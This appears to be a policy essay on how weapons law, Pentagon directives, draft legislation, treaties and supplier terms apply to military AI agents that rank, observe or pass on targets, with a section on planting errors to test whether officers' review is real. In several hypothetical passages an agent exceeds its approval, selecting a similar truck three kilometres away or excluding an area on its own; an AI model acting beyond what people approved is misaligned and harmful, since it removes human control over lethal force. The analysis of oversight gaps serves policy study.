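A headquarters also needs to know whether its officers carefully review the options they approve. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show how careful the review was. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. If officers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, they are probably catching between about 60% and 86% of errors of that kind. This catch rate is a much better measure of review than the approval rate, which also depends on how good the agent is.

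Planted errors are dangerous in targeting, so staff should use them in exercises or on a system that cannot pass a false option to a weapon. Officers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, or dislike being watched. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. It is better to use the results to adjust workloads and breaks than to rank officers.

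If officers miss most of the planted errors even when they have enough time and can see the rejected options, a headquarters should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It would then have to take the task away from the agent, or openly treat the task as delegated and test the agent as a system that decides by itself. Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic but warns that nominal human involvement is "window dressing" that distracts from other ways to reduce risk.

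## How weapons law and policy apply to agents that do not fire

An officer's approval can be a weak check on an agent, so the rules for the agent itself matter more. Most rules on military autonomy cover weapons that select and engage targets. An agent may largely determine what a weapon hits, but armed forces can classify it as decision support, which those rules mostly do not cover.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

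The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

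Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that U.S. policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how the forces work, but the directive does not require it.

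A weapon's classification determines how closely senior officials review it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Every weapon the directive covers still needs realistic testing, a legal review, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

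The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover Army Cyber Command's agents, and it would not cover the planned attack software ECHOTRIBBLE.

### Ranking, looking and passing on a target

Suppose an agent gives an officer a ranked list of vehicles that may be missile launchers. If the Pentagon treats the agent as separate software, the directive does not apply. If the agent is part of a weapon system, its work matches functions the directive allows in semi-autonomous weapons, such as identifying potential targets and cueing them to operators. An operator must keep control over which targets to engage. Neither classification leads to senior review.

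The officer who approves a vehicle as a target makes the official selection, and the directive sets no minimum for how much of the evidence that officer must have seen. However, an agent that puts the vehicle at the top of the list has arguably already selected it, because the directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

The directive does not cover an agent that sends an unarmed drone to observe, even if the flight determines which vehicle the force attacks. If the drone carries a missile, the directive covers the aircraft and its weapon, even though the agent may have made the same choice for the same reasons.

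In the third case, an officer approves a strike on one truck and the agent passes the truck's position to a missile battery. This is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, and the directive even allows software to decide when to fire. If the truck drives away and the agent finds a similar one three kilometres further on, the agent is still tracking an approved target only if it has found the same truck. Otherwise it has selected a target by itself, and the battery has become part of an autonomous weapon that no senior official reviewed.

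Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with drones. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive is unclear on whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks thought to have been in the formation. An agent could face this question more often than a drone, since it can search reports and intercepts for a target that its sensors have lost. A headquarters could avoid the problem by requiring new approval whenever the agent loses track of an approved target.

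Approving "any launcher east of the river" would approve only a class of target, so the agent and battery together would still amount to an autonomous weapon and need senior review.

The directive also requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. It does not mention an agent's accumulated memory.

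### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum does not mention agents, but it requires all AI that national security agencies adopt, whether in a ranking agent or a missile, to be "controllable". This means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

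The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, again within 90 days. That policy could include rules for decision support, even if the directive remains limited to weapons. It would fill a gap, because NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, as Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* notes.

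The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the revision, and therefore whether a new text deals with agents. A December article by Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, does not mention a revision. This is only weak evidence that there was no revision, since the article is about a proposed headquarters for the military's drones and robots.

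Some in Congress doubted that 90 days was long enough. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including by systems that only recommend targets. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such an incident, and that this risk would give adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing one.

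Improving the directive's text would be only part of the work. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

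### Whether the software is itself a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system. The directive's test concerns who selects and engages targets, whatever the system is made of, so software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides what to strike could meet it as well as a drone could. Officials still apply the category to the munition, but CSIS would extend it to any agent, whether inside a munition or directing one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

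CSIS cites Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A system called Delta helps Ukrainian forces coordinate around 400 types of drone. The example shows that much depends on such software, but not that the software already attacks by itself. CSIS reports that one small attack drone still needs three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

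The proposed definition is also narrower than CSIS's explanation of it. CSIS writes that, under this definition, the directive would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include an agent that ranks targets for an officer, and perhaps a supply planner that sends ammunition to a battery. But the definition itself would exclude the ranking agent, because that agent cannot engage targets without further intervention.

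CSIS also relies on NSPM-11, which it interprets as placing accountability at every level of command. That passage of the memorandum concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, so it has little bearing on targeting. The memorandum's requirement that AI be controllable better supports CSIS's position.

Just Security argues for keeping the present categories and clarifying them, mainly because a weapon's autonomy depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator reportedly has to decide whether it attacks. Under a definition based on capability, the drone would count as autonomous no matter how carefully the force restricted its use.

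An agent's classification should depend on how strictly the restriction on it is enforced. If the weapon's own software rejects any target that an officer has not approved, it makes sense to treat the arrangement as semi-autonomous. If the only barrier is an instruction to the model or staff habit, it is safer to apply the capability test.

The two positions overlap. Just Security also calls on the Pentagon to specify where agents that plan and execute many steps belong, and accepts that autonomy may move from individual weapons to the network that connects them. But neither definition works well for agents that only advise. Calling every such agent a weapon would subject much staff software to reviews designed for missiles, while excluding them all would ignore their influence on who is attacked.

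### The defence bill in Congress

The House of Representatives has a more direct solution in its draft of the annual defence bill. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a provision on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. The provision lists target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). The Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for such systems but would not have to call them weapons.

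| Agent | 2023 directive | Definition proposed by CSIS | House provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks targets for an officer | Outside, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Outside, because it cannot attack without the officer | Covered |
| Sends an unarmed drone to look | Outside | Outside | Covered if the flight helps to develop a target |
| Passes an approved target to a weapon | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Covered if it could also send a target nobody approved | Covered if it helps choose the weapon or the timing |

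The House provision covers the most but leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, which it finished on 10 June, is more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS reports that the draft would put the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment.

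The Senate draft also treats firing a nuclear weapon differently from choosing its target. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits a senator's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so an agent could still help decide what the weapon would hit.

Much of the extra work would go to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so most of the new tests might not be carried out.

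These drafts date from June, and the final bill may differ. Congress was still working on it on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to waive than its own directive, but also harder to update. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months.

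### International rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare". They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it conducts its own legal reviews.

The treaty's phrase "means or method" could cover an agent that changes how a headquarters finds its targets, even if the agent fires nothing. The American directive requires reviews only for weapon systems, so the treaty gives lawyers a better basis for examining an agent that ranks targets. A state that considers the agent ordinary office software could still decide not to review it.

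Because an agent keeps changing after approval, its legal review should expire under the same conditions as the test results it relies on.

Article 57 of the treaty also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, regardless of how the software is classified. If an officer could have opened the original reports but approved the agent's summary instead, a lawyer could argue that the officer had not done everything feasible. The argument is weaker if the officer had two minutes and no access to the reports, but then the fault may lie with whoever set up the process.

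States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and the convention's review conference was due in November 2026. The draft text quoted by Davidovic calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that such weapons comply with international law. A treaty with this wording would cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so a state could exempt its targeting agents by requiring a person to sign off on each strike. Davidovic would answer that this signature does not provide the judgment the draft calls for.

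The REAIM process, a series of international meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, has a wider scope. Its expert commission considers the whole life cycle of military AI, and one of its main concerns is the erosion of human judgment in decisions about force. This scope clearly covers an agent that ranks targets, but the commission's recommendations do not bind states.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

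Suppose a missile destroys the fuel truck that the launcher agent reported, and the driver was a civilian. The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Under that position the agent can't be blamed, but some questions about the people involved are still hard to answer.

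The officer who approved the strike is the most obvious person to hold responsible. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about a truck is usually not a crime, with or without AI. The armed forces could still discipline an officer who was careless. Whether this officer was careless depends on what the screen showed and how much time there was to check it.

Commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. This doctrine depends on the subordinate being able to commit a crime, which an AI agent cannot do. A case against the commander would therefore have to rest on the commander's own decisions, such as giving the agent access to the battery or ignoring reports that it confused fuel trucks with launchers.

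Developers are harder to hold liable. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military suppliers from many claims about faulty design. One condition is that the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the product met them. This condition is hard to apply to an agent because nobody specified the sequence of steps that led to the fuel truck. A court might decide that the protection does not apply, or that the government accepted the risk when it bought a system that chooses its own steps.

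A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not they relied on an agent. State responsibility does not require finding a guilty individual, so the agent's design affects it less than other forms of responsibility. But victims usually need a government to press their claim, and the state can pay compensation without anyone learning how to prevent the next mistake.

The agent's ability to choose its own steps causes the most trouble when an investigator tries to find the person at fault. With a classifier, the investigator can find out who chose the images and whether anyone opened the one with the truck. In the launcher search, the most important step was excluding the west bank, which the agent did on its own because of the faulty note about the bridge. The officer then approved the best candidate in the remaining area. The investigator may find that each person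 acted reasonably.

Davidovic explains this with two kinds of authority: the right and power to make choices with legal and moral consequences, and the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. An officer who relies on an agent keeps the formal power to choose, but the agent does much of the work of forming those beliefs. The agent cannot take over the duty to form them. The law can still hold the officer to that duty, but this is fair only if the officer had a realistic way to fulfil it.

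A headquarters can reduce this problem by naming in advance who is responsible for each choice it delegates, including which sources the agent may rely on and what it may exclude. The records that the Senate draft requires would then help an investigator trace the bridge note to one person's area of responsibility.

### Limits set by suppliers

A company's terms of use can also restrict what customers do with its model. Unlike the directive, these terms apply to the model itself, so they can cover an agent that is not connected to a weapon.

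The Pentagon has tried to remove these limits. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon acted against Anthropic for refusing to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Anthropic's two conditions did not cover most targeting agents. The Congressional Research Service lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. None of these uses necessarily involved a fully autonomous weapon. The company's limit on such weapons was nearly the same as the directive's, so an agent that ranked targets for an officer could comply with both.

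Supporters of such limits can argue that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. The Pentagon is concerned that a company could withdraw a system during a war. NSPM-11 therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes would also help testers, because a supplier could not replace the model behind an approved agent without notice.

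The August court ruling against Anthropic's "supply-chain risk" designation left the wider dispute unresolved. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and since June, NSPM-11 has given the White House another way to exclude suppliers. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year.

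A supplier could write terms that suit agents better, for example by requiring that officers can see the candidates an agent rejected. Such terms would bind only that supplier's customers, and the Pentagon already has other suppliers.
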